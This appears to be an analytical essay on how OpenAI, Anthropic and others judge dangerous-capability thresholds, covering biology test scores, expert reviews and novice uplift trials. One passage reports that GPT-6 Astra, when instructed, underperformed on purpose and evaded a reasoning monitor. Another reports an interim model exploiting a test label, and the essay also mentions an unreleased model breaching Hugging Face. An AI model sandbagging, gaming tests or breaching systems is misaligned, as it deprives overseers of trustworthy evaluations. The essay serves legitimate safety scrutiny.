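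The charge doesn't fit Google DeepMind's April 2026 revision well, because the company added an earlier level and kept the critical level above it. But the two levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons differ only in whether the harm is "significant" or "severe", and *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* notes that the framework doesn't explain the difference. The company therefore has a lot of room to decide which level a model has reached.

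In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised a sharper focus and stronger requirements for safeguards. A critic, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the resulting High standard "super vague" and could not tell how much assurance would be enough. But three months after the rewrite, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology, so the new wording hadn't stopped it from applying that level.

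The 2025 framework was much less complete on Critical. OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached that level, and was to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. On August 18, 2026, with Astra possibly at that level, OpenAI was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run, but some work on Astra continued under stricter security. Whether this complies with the 2025 framework depends on whether the August rules count as the missing standard.

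OpenAI also described the verdict in looser terms than it had used to define the level. The 2025 text required working exploits "of all severity levels" in many hardened critical systems. The September summary, written for the public, mentions neither all severity levels nor critical systems. It doesn't change the definition, but it makes the level look easier to reach than it was.

Some threshold revisions are corrections. In October 2024, Anthropic downgraded its threshold for autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself and gathers the resources to keep running. Reaching the threshold would no longer automatically trigger stronger safeguards, only more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic said it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned about the threats, and now thought abilities at that level did not need ASL-3 safeguards. A ban on loosening thresholds would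 stop companies from fixing mistakes like this. But a revision is much easier to trust if it comes well before any model is close to the threshold than if it comes two weeks after the company has admitted it is struggling to rule out that a model has crossed it.

### When models outgrow a test

A threshold can also shift in practice while its wording stays the same, because developers change the tests they use to check whether a model has reached it. A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. The developer then retires the test, as OpenAI has done with some of its biology tests, and uses a harder one or relies more on judgement.

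In a hypothetical example, a developer clears any model that scores below 80% on a test. Three successive models score 60%, 85% and 98%. Only the first is cleared, but a score of 98% could come from a model just past the threshold or from one far beyond it. The developer brings in a harder test, and the next model scores 30%, which can't be compared with the earlier scores. The developer also has to choose a new cutoff. By then it has a good idea of what its current models can do, so it could easily set the cutoff just above what they would score.

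Harder tests are still worth having, as Gemini 3 Pro's results on the newer cybersecurity challenges showed, but it is a mistake to disregard the old result when replacing a test. If a developer once thought a low score was good evidence of safety, a high score should make it at least somewhat more worried, even if the test later turns out to have been too easy.

Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance in October 2024, partly because the most accurate ones changed too often for its board to approve them first. In February 2026 it hoped to develop new ways of assessing models' ability to do AI research as the current ones saturated. By August, its best task-based tests of that ability had saturated. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report, found that Anthropic still rated the risk as low but with noticeably less conviction.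 When models no longer fail any of the tests, a risk rating depends much more on who makes it.

### Other developers

Meta, xAI and Chinese laboratories use definitions that are even harder to compare with these. Meta's framework of February 2025 reserves its highest level for a model that would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario, so a model that only matched a rival's dangerous one might not qualify. xAI's framework of August 2025 accepts a model for release if it answers fewer than one in 20 restricted questions. This test measures refusals rather than capability, so a very capable model could pass. Mowshowitz also recounts Elon Musk's remark that xAI has no safety department because everyone there is responsible for safety.

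The Shanghai AI Laboratory uses yellow lines as early warnings and red lines to mark intolerable risk. In July 2025 it reported that none of the Chinese and Western models it had tested, which are far weaker than today's, had crossed a red line. But it could not rule out that most had passed the yellow line for biology and chemistry.

### The incentives of developers that judge themselves

Developers have a reason to understate a danger, because crossing a threshold is expensive. OpenAI says that its new security standards brought "great cost and delays" to its research. It also has to worry about competitors that don't bear such costs. Its framework allows it to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protections. OpenAI would have to say so publicly, find that overall risk did not meaningfully rise, and stay more protective than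 the other developer. Such a clause gives a developer less reason to deny that its model has crossed a threshold, but it also weakens the guarantee that a crossing will lead to stronger safeguards.

Developers also face the opposite temptation, to advertise dangerous capabilities, because a model that can break into well-protected systems is an impressive product. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release of GPT-6 Astra on September 3, called the model the most capable OpenAI had broadly deployed and, in the next sentence, its first to reach Critical in cybersecurity.

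Which temptation is stronger probably depends on how much the rating would disrupt the company's work. Once a company has built the safeguards for a level, it can reuse most of them, so rating the next model at the same level adds little work. The first Critical rating came with more disruption. OpenAI had paused training and put its largest run on hold, although it was also responding to an incident in which another of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Publicity alone is a poor explanation for measures like these. But OpenAI released Astra two days after confirming the rating, so the rating did little to delay sales. A finding that a model is safe deserves the most suspicion when the opposite finding would have stopped a release.

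Outside reviewers can help if they have access to enough information. The evaluation group METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on five passages missing from the public version and on answers to more than two dozen questions. According to The Next Web, the trust that helps oversee Anthropic had not asked for an outside review of the August report. In November, OpenAI brought in the research groups METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce to work on site under rules about conflicts of interest and publication. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes their task as evaluating alignment, safeguards and monitoring, so OpenAI still decides whether a model has crossed a threshold.

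## Biology: what test scores and expert reviews show

Biology was the first domain in which developers put stronger safeguards on a model. By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both treating their best models as past the early biology threshold but judged them to be below the higher one. The evidence that the models have passed the early threshold comes largely from written questions, while the judgment that they remain below the higher one depends, especially at Anthropic, on the opinions of a few experts.

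### The bottleneck each threshold assumes

OpenAI's early threshold, High, is for models that can give "meaningful assistance" to novices trying to create known threats. Anthropic's CB-1 is for models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain known weapons and use them. OpenAI suspects that hands-on laboratory skill is one of the main things novices lack, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A published procedure leaves out much of what an experienced scientist knows from practice, and a beginner whose experiment fails may not know why. OpenAI therefore tests for High mostly by describing failed experiments and asking the model how to fix them.

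The higher thresholds are about people who already have that skill. OpenAI's Critical threshold covers models that could help an expert develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or do all of the engineering without a human. A model reaches Anthropic's CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that novel weapons require, a wording the company adopted in May 2026. Both companies test for this expertise because a well-funded team can hire competent laboratory workers but can't easily hire one of the few specialists able to come up with a dangerous new design.

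These tests are useful only if their hypotheses about what stops people are right. If novices mostly fail because of clumsiness, impatience or a lack of equipment, a model could answer every troubleshooting question correctly without helping them much. Written tests can't check this, but trials in which novices do real laboratory work can. OpenAI also bases its chemistry rating on biology results because it thinks biological attacks could be worse, so the rating is weak evidence about chemical weapons.

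### The four tests behind Astra's High rating

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra High in biology in September 2026. It used four written tests, along with red teaming, outside testing and earlier laboratory studies. It based the indicative score for each written test on human experts' performance.

| Test | Made by | Questions | Experts compared | Indicative score | Astra | Astra, counting refusals as correct |
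|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | SecureBio | 322 | 36 virologists | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | OpenAI, from a FutureHouse dataset | 108 | 19 scientists with doctorates | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific | 60 | Experts' most common answers | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | OpenAI, with scientists who wrote up their own procedures | 156 | 12 scientists with doctorates | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

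The VCT result looks the most impressive. Each question describes a situation in a virology laboratory, sometimes with an image, followed by four to ten statements. The model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. A question with ten statements has 1,024 possible answers, so a guess is very unlikely to be right. The virologists averaged only 22.1%, and Astra scored two and a half times that. ChatGPT agent's 2025 score isn't comparable because it comes from a version on which people averaged 40%.

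Astra failed ProtocolQA regardless of how OpenAI counted the refusals. Its score of 41.4% was even slightly below the experts' median of 42%, which ChatGPT agent had also missed more than a year earlier. This is surprising because the questions involve glaring errors in common published procedures, and Astra beat the experts' mark on TroubleshootingBench, which has subtler errors in procedures that aren't available online. Models may have improved very little at this kind of problem, but it seems at least as likely that the test measures something else, such as whether a model finds the particular fix the question-writer had in mind.

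The indicative scores are also less reliable than they look. OpenAI set the one for TroubleshootingBench at the 80th percentile of 12 people, roughly the third-best score, so one or two stronger volunteers could have raised it noticeably. This matters less for Astra because its margin was 12 points.

### How to count a refusal

Astra refused some questions, and on some tests it refused notably more often than earlier models did. OpenAI counts every refusal as a correct answer, which gives an upper limit on the model's knowledge. This scoring choice affects whether Astra passes the tacit-knowledge test, but not whether it passes three of the others.

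OpenAI's percentages imply that Astra got 38 of the 60 questions right and 6 wrong, and refused or didn't fully answer the other 16. There are three obvious ways to turn this into a score:

- Counting refusals as wrong gives 38/60, or 63.3%, which is well below the indicative score of 80%.
- Counting them as right gives (38 + 16)/60, or 90%, which is above it.
- Leaving them out gives 38/44, or 86.4%, which is also above it.

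So Astra passes two or three of the four tests, depending on the method. It needed 48 correct answers to reach 80%, so it would have had to get 10 right out of the 16 questions it didn't fully answer. With the same accuracy as on the other questions, it would have got about 14 right. By guessing among the four options, it would have got about 4 right, for a total score of 70%.

Leaving refusals out seems the fairest method, but it assumes the refused questions were no harder than the others. Safety training makes a model refuse the questions that sound most dangerous, and these could easily be the hardest. The sample is also only 44 questions, so the margin of error around 86.4% runs from about 73% to 94%, which includes the indicative score.

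Counting refusals as wrong is the worst choice for this purpose, because it hides ability that the model may have. But if refusals count as right, a model that refused all 60 questions would score 100%, and a model can appear to become more capable when it has only become more cautious. OpenAI recognises the problem, and attributes the very large jumps in some scores mostly to its safety training. It would be better to give the questions to a helpful-only version, as OpenAI did in its tests for the higher threshold, but it published no such results for these four tests.

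OpenAI counted three passes and concluded that, as a precaution, it should treat Astra as having reached the High level. It is considering retiring two of the three tests, the tacit-knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench, because they may be saturated. It also says further laboratory studies could change its conclusion. Elsewhere in the same document, however, it writes that Astra "reaches" the High level.

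Anthropic is inconsistent in the same way. In the summary of its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judges that the model "has CB-1 capabilities". A few pages later, it calls it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes the threshold and says it conservatively treats its models as CB-1. The cautious statements fit the evidence better, because neither company's written tests can show what a novice could do in a laboratory.

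Anthropic also uses the VCT, but its indicative score is the average expert's 22.1%, so a model could pass by Anthropic's standard and fail by OpenAI's. Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on the VCT. It also scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks with an indicative score of 0.80. Small differences on these tests mean very little. When Anthropic updated the software that runs the VCT, Claude Opus 5 went from 59% to 55% and Claude Mythos 5 from 56% to 59%, which reversed their order. Mythos 5 had earlier lost marks on one of the long tasks partly because it gave shorter answers than its predecessors and skipped small steps that earn credit.

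### Astra's results on biological design

OpenAI uses a separate set of four tests for the Critical level. It kept one from an earlier set and introduced the other three with Astra. All four involve predicting the results of real experiments, and the three new ones use unpublished data.

| What the model predicts | How OpenAI scores it | Indicative score | Astra's best | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
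| Whether variants of a virus used in gene therapy assemble properly | Rank correlation (1 is a perfect ordering) | 0.600 | 0.528 | 0.529 |
| How small changes affect a human protein | Share of the variation explained | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| How well certain viruses enter the cells of different animals | Composite score | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Which mutations appear as a virus of bacteria evolves | Prediction error (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 | Not given |

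Astra missed all four indicative scores, and it was clearly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, on only one of the three tests with scores for both. The mutation test uses a logarithmic scale, so Astra's gap of 3.18 from the indicative score is larger than it looks. If the score is an average per mutation in natural logarithms, as is usual, Astra gave the mutations that occurred about 1/24 of the probability needed to reach the indicative score (e^3.18 ≈ 24).

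OpenAI found these indicative scores difficult to set. It chose preliminary figures after internal discussions, and for the three new tests it also surveyed 14 outside experts. The tasks are also quite different from weapons design. One concerns an ordinary human protein and another a virus that can't infect people. Even passing all four tests would not have shown that Astra could help design a weapon. The failures are more informative if a model that can't make these fairly constrained predictions would also struggle with an open-ended design problem, which is plausible but hasn't been shown.

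The two tests that OpenAI is retiring show how easily flaws in this kind of test can inflate scores. In one, the model had to identify which of five similar proteins binds to a target, without being told that exactly one does. Some interim versions of the model worked this out from a label in the test environment that included "single_true". A model that knows this can guess at random and be right 20% of the time, compared with the old indicative score of 30%. The final version of Astra scored 0%. In the other test, OpenAI judged DNA designs by another program's predictions, so a model could in principle do well by learning that program's mistakes. Astra scored 11% against an indicative score of 90%.

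SecureBio also tested Astra before its release, and its results are a little more worrying. SecureBio left refusals out of its scores. Astra scored 57.8% on the VCT, the highest SecureBio had seen from any model, but did no better than Sol on two other knowledge tests (65.9% against 66.5%, and 61.6% against 67.6%). Its gains were clearer on practical computer work. In a test of rebuilding biological AI tools from published papers, Astra's helpful-only version reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for Sol. The Astra versions were also the first models to produce usable protein designs within SecureBio's limits on time and computing power.

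Low scores would also mean little if the model had held back on purpose. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had failed on purpose, compared with nearly 100% for Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model covertly underperforming. Astra was following instructions, which is very different from choosing to underperform, but the result means OpenAI now has to rely more on other evidence that a model is trying.

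### Why Claude Mythos 5 was hard to judge

Three months earlier, Anthropic had come closer to finding that a model crossed its higher threshold, CB-2. In June 2026 it released the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5, for general use with strict safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5, for vetted users with looser ones. Anthropic concluded that the model did not cross CB-2, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It considered Mythos 5 close to the threshold and thought the model might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas.

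The strongest evidence came from a planning exercise about protecting crops. Six biologists with doctorates each worked with someone skilled at using language models, and each pair had 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical engineered plant disease. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease, two of them world-leading, and the other three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams beat every specialist team on both scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

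If a model can make a generalist as good as a world-leading specialist, it is doing more or less what CB-2 describes. But with only six teams, generalists would have taken the top two places by luck one time in five if the two groups had been equally good (3/6 × 2/5). We therefore can't tell from a result like this whether the model closed the gap completely or left specialists with a modest advantage. Every team also used the model, so the exercise couldn't measure how big the gap would have been without it. Specialist knowledge may not have helped much on this task.

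Mythos 5 was better than any other model Anthropic had tested at predicting which gene-therapy viruses would assemble. It also stayed accurate when given misleading training data, which had made earlier models less accurate. Experts who tried to get dangerous help from it called it the strongest model they had evaluated, and several said it had done work they would otherwise have taken to a specialist consultant.

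Anthropic gave two main reasons for placing the model below CB-2. First, it rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new, though it was very good at combining published ones. Second, its strategic judgement was poor. It sometimes went ahead with plans after identifying flaws in them, and it did not account for how errors build up over a long project. In a trial with five three-person teams, every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic also said that it could not check whether the model's biological designs would work, and that AI systems usually do worse in real settings than on well-defined tests.

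Anthropic found that Mythos 5 couldn't substitute for "most forms" of world-class expertise, but a team missing one kind of specialist only needs a substitute for that one. The best counterargument is that CB-2 covers the whole process from design to deployment, so a team that uses a model to fill one gap must still find people to fill the others. The strength of that counterargument depends on how many rare specialists such a project needs, which the published evidence doesn't settle.

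Anthropic also thought Mythos 5 could probably speed up expert teams working on novel weapons and "materially increase their chances of success". This falls short of replacing an expert, but it concerned Anthropic enough to tighten its safeguards, even though it had not found that the model crossed a threshold. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. These safeguards work only for people who use the model through Anthropic. Anthropic thought a determined, well-resourced state would have a significant chance of accessing the unprotected capabilities, for instance by stealing the weights, though it saw no sign that states were making this a priority. It rated the risk from novel weapons as low, but higher than for any of its previous models.

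### The expert reviews of Mythos 5.1

Mythos 5.1 followed on September 1, 2026, and Anthropic sounded more certain about it. Anthropic had experts work through weapons scenarios with a helpful-only version and rate its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and simple searches) to 4 (rare insights on par with a world-leading expert's). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time. Those who had also tested Mythos 5 rated the new model the same or lower. Two of the three chemistry experts compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third rated it 0. No expert has yet given any Anthropic model a 4.

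A 4 is close to what CB-2 requires, so this is fairly direct evidence against a crossing. The chemists' disagreement is harder to interpret. One found the model useless and two found it as good as a specialist, but they may have had different problems in mind or different skill at using it, so an average wouldn't mean much.

Anthropic repeated the crop exercise with five biologists. This time the two specialist teams did slightly better than the three generalist teams, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. Since Mythos 5.1 was if anything slightly more capable than Mythos 5, the generalists' lead in June was probably partly luck. Together, the two exercises suggest that the model makes up for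 most of a generalist's disadvantage in planning, and that specialists are still a little ahead because they notice technical problems that the model misses.

The automated test results alone would not have been enough to clear the model. One test was a challenge in analysing and designing genetic sequences. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics had previously given it to 57 people from the top of the American job market in that field. Mythos 5.1 did better than 90% of them at predicting how sequences would perform, and one of its eight attempts beat the best human. It also passed another Dyno test, on gene-therapy viruses.

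Astra failed OpenAI's version of that last test, but the two companies set different pass marks, so this doesn't show that Mythos 5.1 is the better designer. To pass Anthropic's version, a model must beat ESM-2, a freely available AI model of proteins. On OpenAI's version, Astra scored 0.528, well above ESM-2's 0.288 but below OpenAI's pass mark of 0.600. OpenAI also supplies thousands of worked examples, while Anthropic's basic version supplies none. Anthropic treats its tests as early indicators of an ability that is necessary but not sufficient for CB-2.

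Anthropic therefore based its verdict on the weaknesses its reviewers had found. The model still produced few new ideas and tended to settle on the same design however people prompted it. It also misreported the conclusions of published studies and presented guesses as firm figures. The last two weaknesses are especially relevant to CB-2 because it takes an expert to catch such mistakes, so a team couldn't use the model in place of one.

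The reviewers mostly used an earlier helpful-only version, and Anthropic suspects its weaknesses were somewhat worse than the finished model's. Better prompting and tools reduced some problems, though the lack of ideas persisted. Anthropic said these caveats modestly lowered its confidence. Three weeks later, it reached the same verdict on Claude Opus 5.5, which differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several of its disqualifying weaknesses.

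### Objections from outside

An independent review of the published evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 was unlikely to have crossed CB-2, but criticized how Anthropic had reached its verdict. One criticism was that the verdict depended heavily on a small number of experts, possibly fewer than ten in all and only three for chemistry.

Small panels are a particular problem if a model's ability varies between fields. Suppose a model could replace a leading specialist in one field out of five, and each expert tests a single field picked at random. Three experts would all miss the dangerous field about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 51%). Ten would all miss it about 11% of the time. Anthropic had suggested in June that a model might be able to replace experts "in a few areas", which is the pattern a panel of three is likely to miss.

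The reviewers also thought that Anthropic might have underestimated the model on Dyno's sequence challenge by giving it too few resources. Its budget was one million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes), which cost about $50. The human participants had two to three hours, worth $300 to $750 at the $150 to $250 an hour that the reviewers assumed for such specialists. Allowing for other differences, the reviewers estimated that the human participants had two to ten times the model's resources. Anthropic's own results give this some support, since scores improved on every measure when it allowed Mythos 5.1 two million tokens and showed it earlier attempts by another model.

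This objection probably matters less to the verdict than the size of the panels does. Mythos 5.1 already did better than most of the human participants, and Anthropic's reasons for keeping it below CB-2 concerned abilities that the challenge doesn't measure. A higher score would have made the model look more capable without showing that it could come up with new ideas or judge a plan well.

The reviewers' strongest concern was the lack of an outside assessment. Anthropic had given outsiders a version of the model to test for risks from automated research, but it disclosed nothing comparable for chemical and biological weapons. Dyno marked its own challenge and independent experts graded the crop exercise, but as far as Anthropic has disclosed, no outsider saw all of the evidence and judged whether it supported the verdict. SecureBio had done something like this for one of Anthropic's Risk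 Reports, so it is feasible. It would be most valuable for a verdict like this one, which depends on experts' private conversations with a model, because readers have no way to check those conversations.

The problem gets worse as models outgrow the written tests. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the September system card, argues that the CB-2 evaluations have drifted from formal tests into "what are largely vibe checks". That is a bit harsh, since the process has rating scales and independent graders, but Anthropic hasn't said what rating or result would lead it to declare the threshold crossed.

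### The verdict on Mythos 5.2

In November 2026, Anthropic again found that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of Anthropic's latest planning exercises, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare earths. Graders estimated that the virus plans would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for plans made with Opus 5.5. Of the 16 participants in the virus exercise, 13 thought they couldn't have finished in time without the model.

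The plans were not very good. A team of specialists wrote the best one, and no plan to date had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found that the model still made subtle errors of judgement throughout, such as citing studies that were only loosely relevant and overrating how new its ideas were. For CB-2, the low feasibility scores matter more than the time saved, because a model can save people weeks of work and still leave them with a plan that probably won't succeed.

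Mowshowitz agrees with the verdict and thinks such a small improvement is unlikely to have taken the model over the threshold. But he wants to know what higher number would have counted as a crossing, and he doubts that this method would give advance warning of a sudden jump. Someone might learn to work around the weaknesses that keep these models below CB-2, with better tools or a cleverer way of using the model. If that happened after a release, the unchanged model could cross the threshold, and Anthropic's pre-release reviews would have missed it.

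## Biology: whether AI help makes novices more capable

The early biology thresholds are about helping people with basic training, so the most direct test is to give some of these people a model and others only the internet, and compare how far each group gets.

Researchers have tested several times whether AI help makes novices more capable in biology, and the results seem to conflict. On paper and computer tasks, novices with a model did much better than novices without one, but in the only large published trial in a real laboratory, those with a model were no more likely to complete the core work.

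### How an uplift trial works

Random assignment matters because more motivated or skilled participants might otherwise choose the model, making it look more helpful than it is. The control group can use the ordinary internet, since an attacker would have that anyway. The researchers decide beforehand which task both groups will attempt and what counts as success. Ideally, the graders don't know which group produced each result.

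Researchers can report uplift as a ratio or a difference. If 2 of 100 people succeed with the internet alone and 6 of 100 succeed with a model, the ratio is 3 and the difference is 4 percentage points. The ratio sounds dramatic, but the difference shows that four more people would succeed for every 100 who try.

When success is this rare, one person's luck can change the ratio a lot. Researchers therefore also report a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data. A ratio of 1 means the model made no difference. If the interval includes 1, the trial hasn't shown whether the model helps.

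### The laboratory trial of 2025

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial so far. The research nonprofit Active Site ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Earlier hands-on studies had involved ten people or fewer, or covered only short tasks. This trial had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of experience with the main techniques. They worked in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions.

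The researchers assigned 77 people to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The first group could use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4 and o3, with the safety classifiers switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI models before being assigned to a group. They then worked alone, with goals but no instructions, so they had to find a procedure, figure out the equipment and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

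Three of the trial's five tasks were its core: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus used in gene therapy. Together they stand in for building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed all three. Four of the 77 people with access to AI models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

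Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task.

| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting (measuring out tiny volumes of liquid) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning, or assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring the amount of RNA in a sample | 10% | 7% |
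| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant across all participants. Cell culture came closest (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap in cell culture widened to 79.7% with models against 62.5% without, which was significant (P = 0.025). This is some evidence of a real benefit, but the researchers tested only for improvement and did not correct for testing several tasks, and both choices make a significant result easier to get.

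There were other signs that the models helped. People who had them succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, the group with models was ahead on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent leads would be, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four, so a small early lead reappears in later steps.

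The researchers also combined the data from all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and people. They estimated that AI help made success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability of a positive effect was about 86%. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so its result deserves less weight than the main one, but it is probably the best single estimate of how much these models helped.

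### What the trial could have missed

The trial had too few participants for such difficult tasks. Based on pilot work, the researchers assumed that 18.8% of people would complete the core tasks with the internet alone and 40.4% with models. With about 75 people in each group, they would have had a 90% chance of detecting a gap that large. But the tasks were much harder than expected, and only nine people in the whole trial completed all three.

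After the trial, Hong and colleagues calculated what effects it could have detected at the success rate they saw. If the models had doubled a person's odds of success, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had a 36% chance of finding a significant effect. If the models had tripled the odds, raising the success rate to about 17%, the chance would have been 73%. So the trial would probably have missed a near-doubling of the success rate.

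The main result also depends on very few people. If two more people with models had finished, the totals would have been six with models and five without, and the ratio would have been 1.18 instead of 0.79. By the standard formula, a trial would need roughly 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds from this baseline.

The trial was still informative, because people had expected a much larger effect. In a companion study, biology experts and experienced forecasters predicted success rates of 12% without models and 27% with them. A researcher who helped run the trial wrote for METR (2026) that the result surprised most of them and led several people to lower their estimates of current risk. The predicted gain of 15 percentage points now looks very unlikely for those models and novices, though a gain of 5 points does not.

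### The planning trial for Claude Opus 4

Models of the same generation did much better in written planning exercises. To test Claude Opus 4, Anthropic had groups of eight to ten people spend up to two days writing a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans on the key steps.

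| Group | Average score | Ratio to the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | 1 |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Anthropic had decided that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was in the acceptable range, but the company thought it was too close to 2.8 to rule out that the model had reached the early threshold. This result contributed to its decision to apply ASL-3 safeguards.

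Anthropic was right not to rely on Opus 4 being slightly under the 2.8 line, because the ratio depends heavily on the control group's score, which came from about ten people. If they had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the same plans would have put Opus 4 above the line. No model could have reached the upper line of 5, because with a control score of 25%, even a perfect plan would have a ratio of only 4. Anthropic's alternative mark, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, is reachable only if it means a score of 80%, since a gain of 80 points over the control group would put the score above 100%.

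Every participant's plan contained critical failures, so a score of 63% doesn't mean that 63% of the plans would have worked. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that plans written with the Claude 4 models had substantially fewer critical failures. That is real progress, but a single critical failure is enough to make a plan fail, so reducing the number from, say, five to two would not make it work. Anthropic called such trials imperfect proxies because they leave out hands-on know-how, access to materials and persistence.

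Few other developers had tried anything similar. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only one of seven companies, Anthropic, with a trial of this kind.

### Later trials on paper and computer tasks

A larger study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), found even more uplift. Novices worked on eight sets of biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours of work. They were 4.16 times as accurate with models as with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts using the internet but no AI had done four of the sets, and novices with models outscored them on three.

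The estimate comes from only 57 people. Ten participants without a science background answered most of the written questions, switching in a fixed order between working with and without models. The other 47 had a science background and could program, and each usually did one long computer task. Many of the problems were test questions of a kind that models are known to answer well, so a novice could do well by copying a model's answers. The models alone often scored higher than novices who used them.

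The UK's AI Security Institute tested skills somewhat closer to laboratory work. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible procedure for recreating a virus as those with only the internet. The institute checked this in a real laboratory. It also said novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, but without success rates for a control group, this doesn't show how much the models contributed.

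### Why novices gained more on paper than in the laboratory

The obvious explanation for the gap is manual skill. A model can describe how to keep cells free of contamination, but the novice still has to do it. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, probably because a technique is easier to copy after seeing someone do it. The age of the models can't explain the gap, since Zhang and colleagues used o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and the laboratory participants had all three.

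Working scientists report a similar pattern. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall describes a survey-based report in which researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory.

But a lack of manual skill is at best a partial explanation. More than half of the novices who had only the internet succeeded at cell culture, which depends heavily on sterile technique and on judging cells by eye. They did much worse at molecular cloning, where they first had to decide which pieces of DNA to join and how. That decision can be made at a computer, so you would expect a model to help with it. A small pilot that Anthropic ran in 2024 also hints that novices have more manual skill than people assume. Although the procedures were basic, all eight participants did surprisingly well, including those without a model, and the pilot found no uplift.

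In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) used the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to find where the cloning task went wrong. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 77 people with models as requesting the right materials, but many had also requested the wrong pieces of DNA and then used those. Only 33 people used the right pieces in their last attempt, and only 29 of those also used the right method. Since 12 people finished the task, fewer of the failures came from the lab work itself than the original count suggested.

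Sixty people requested materials and 48 failed, but 31 of those 48 were following a plan that could not have worked. Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 12 (41%) succeeded. The models had often given wrong advice, which a novice had little chance of noticing.

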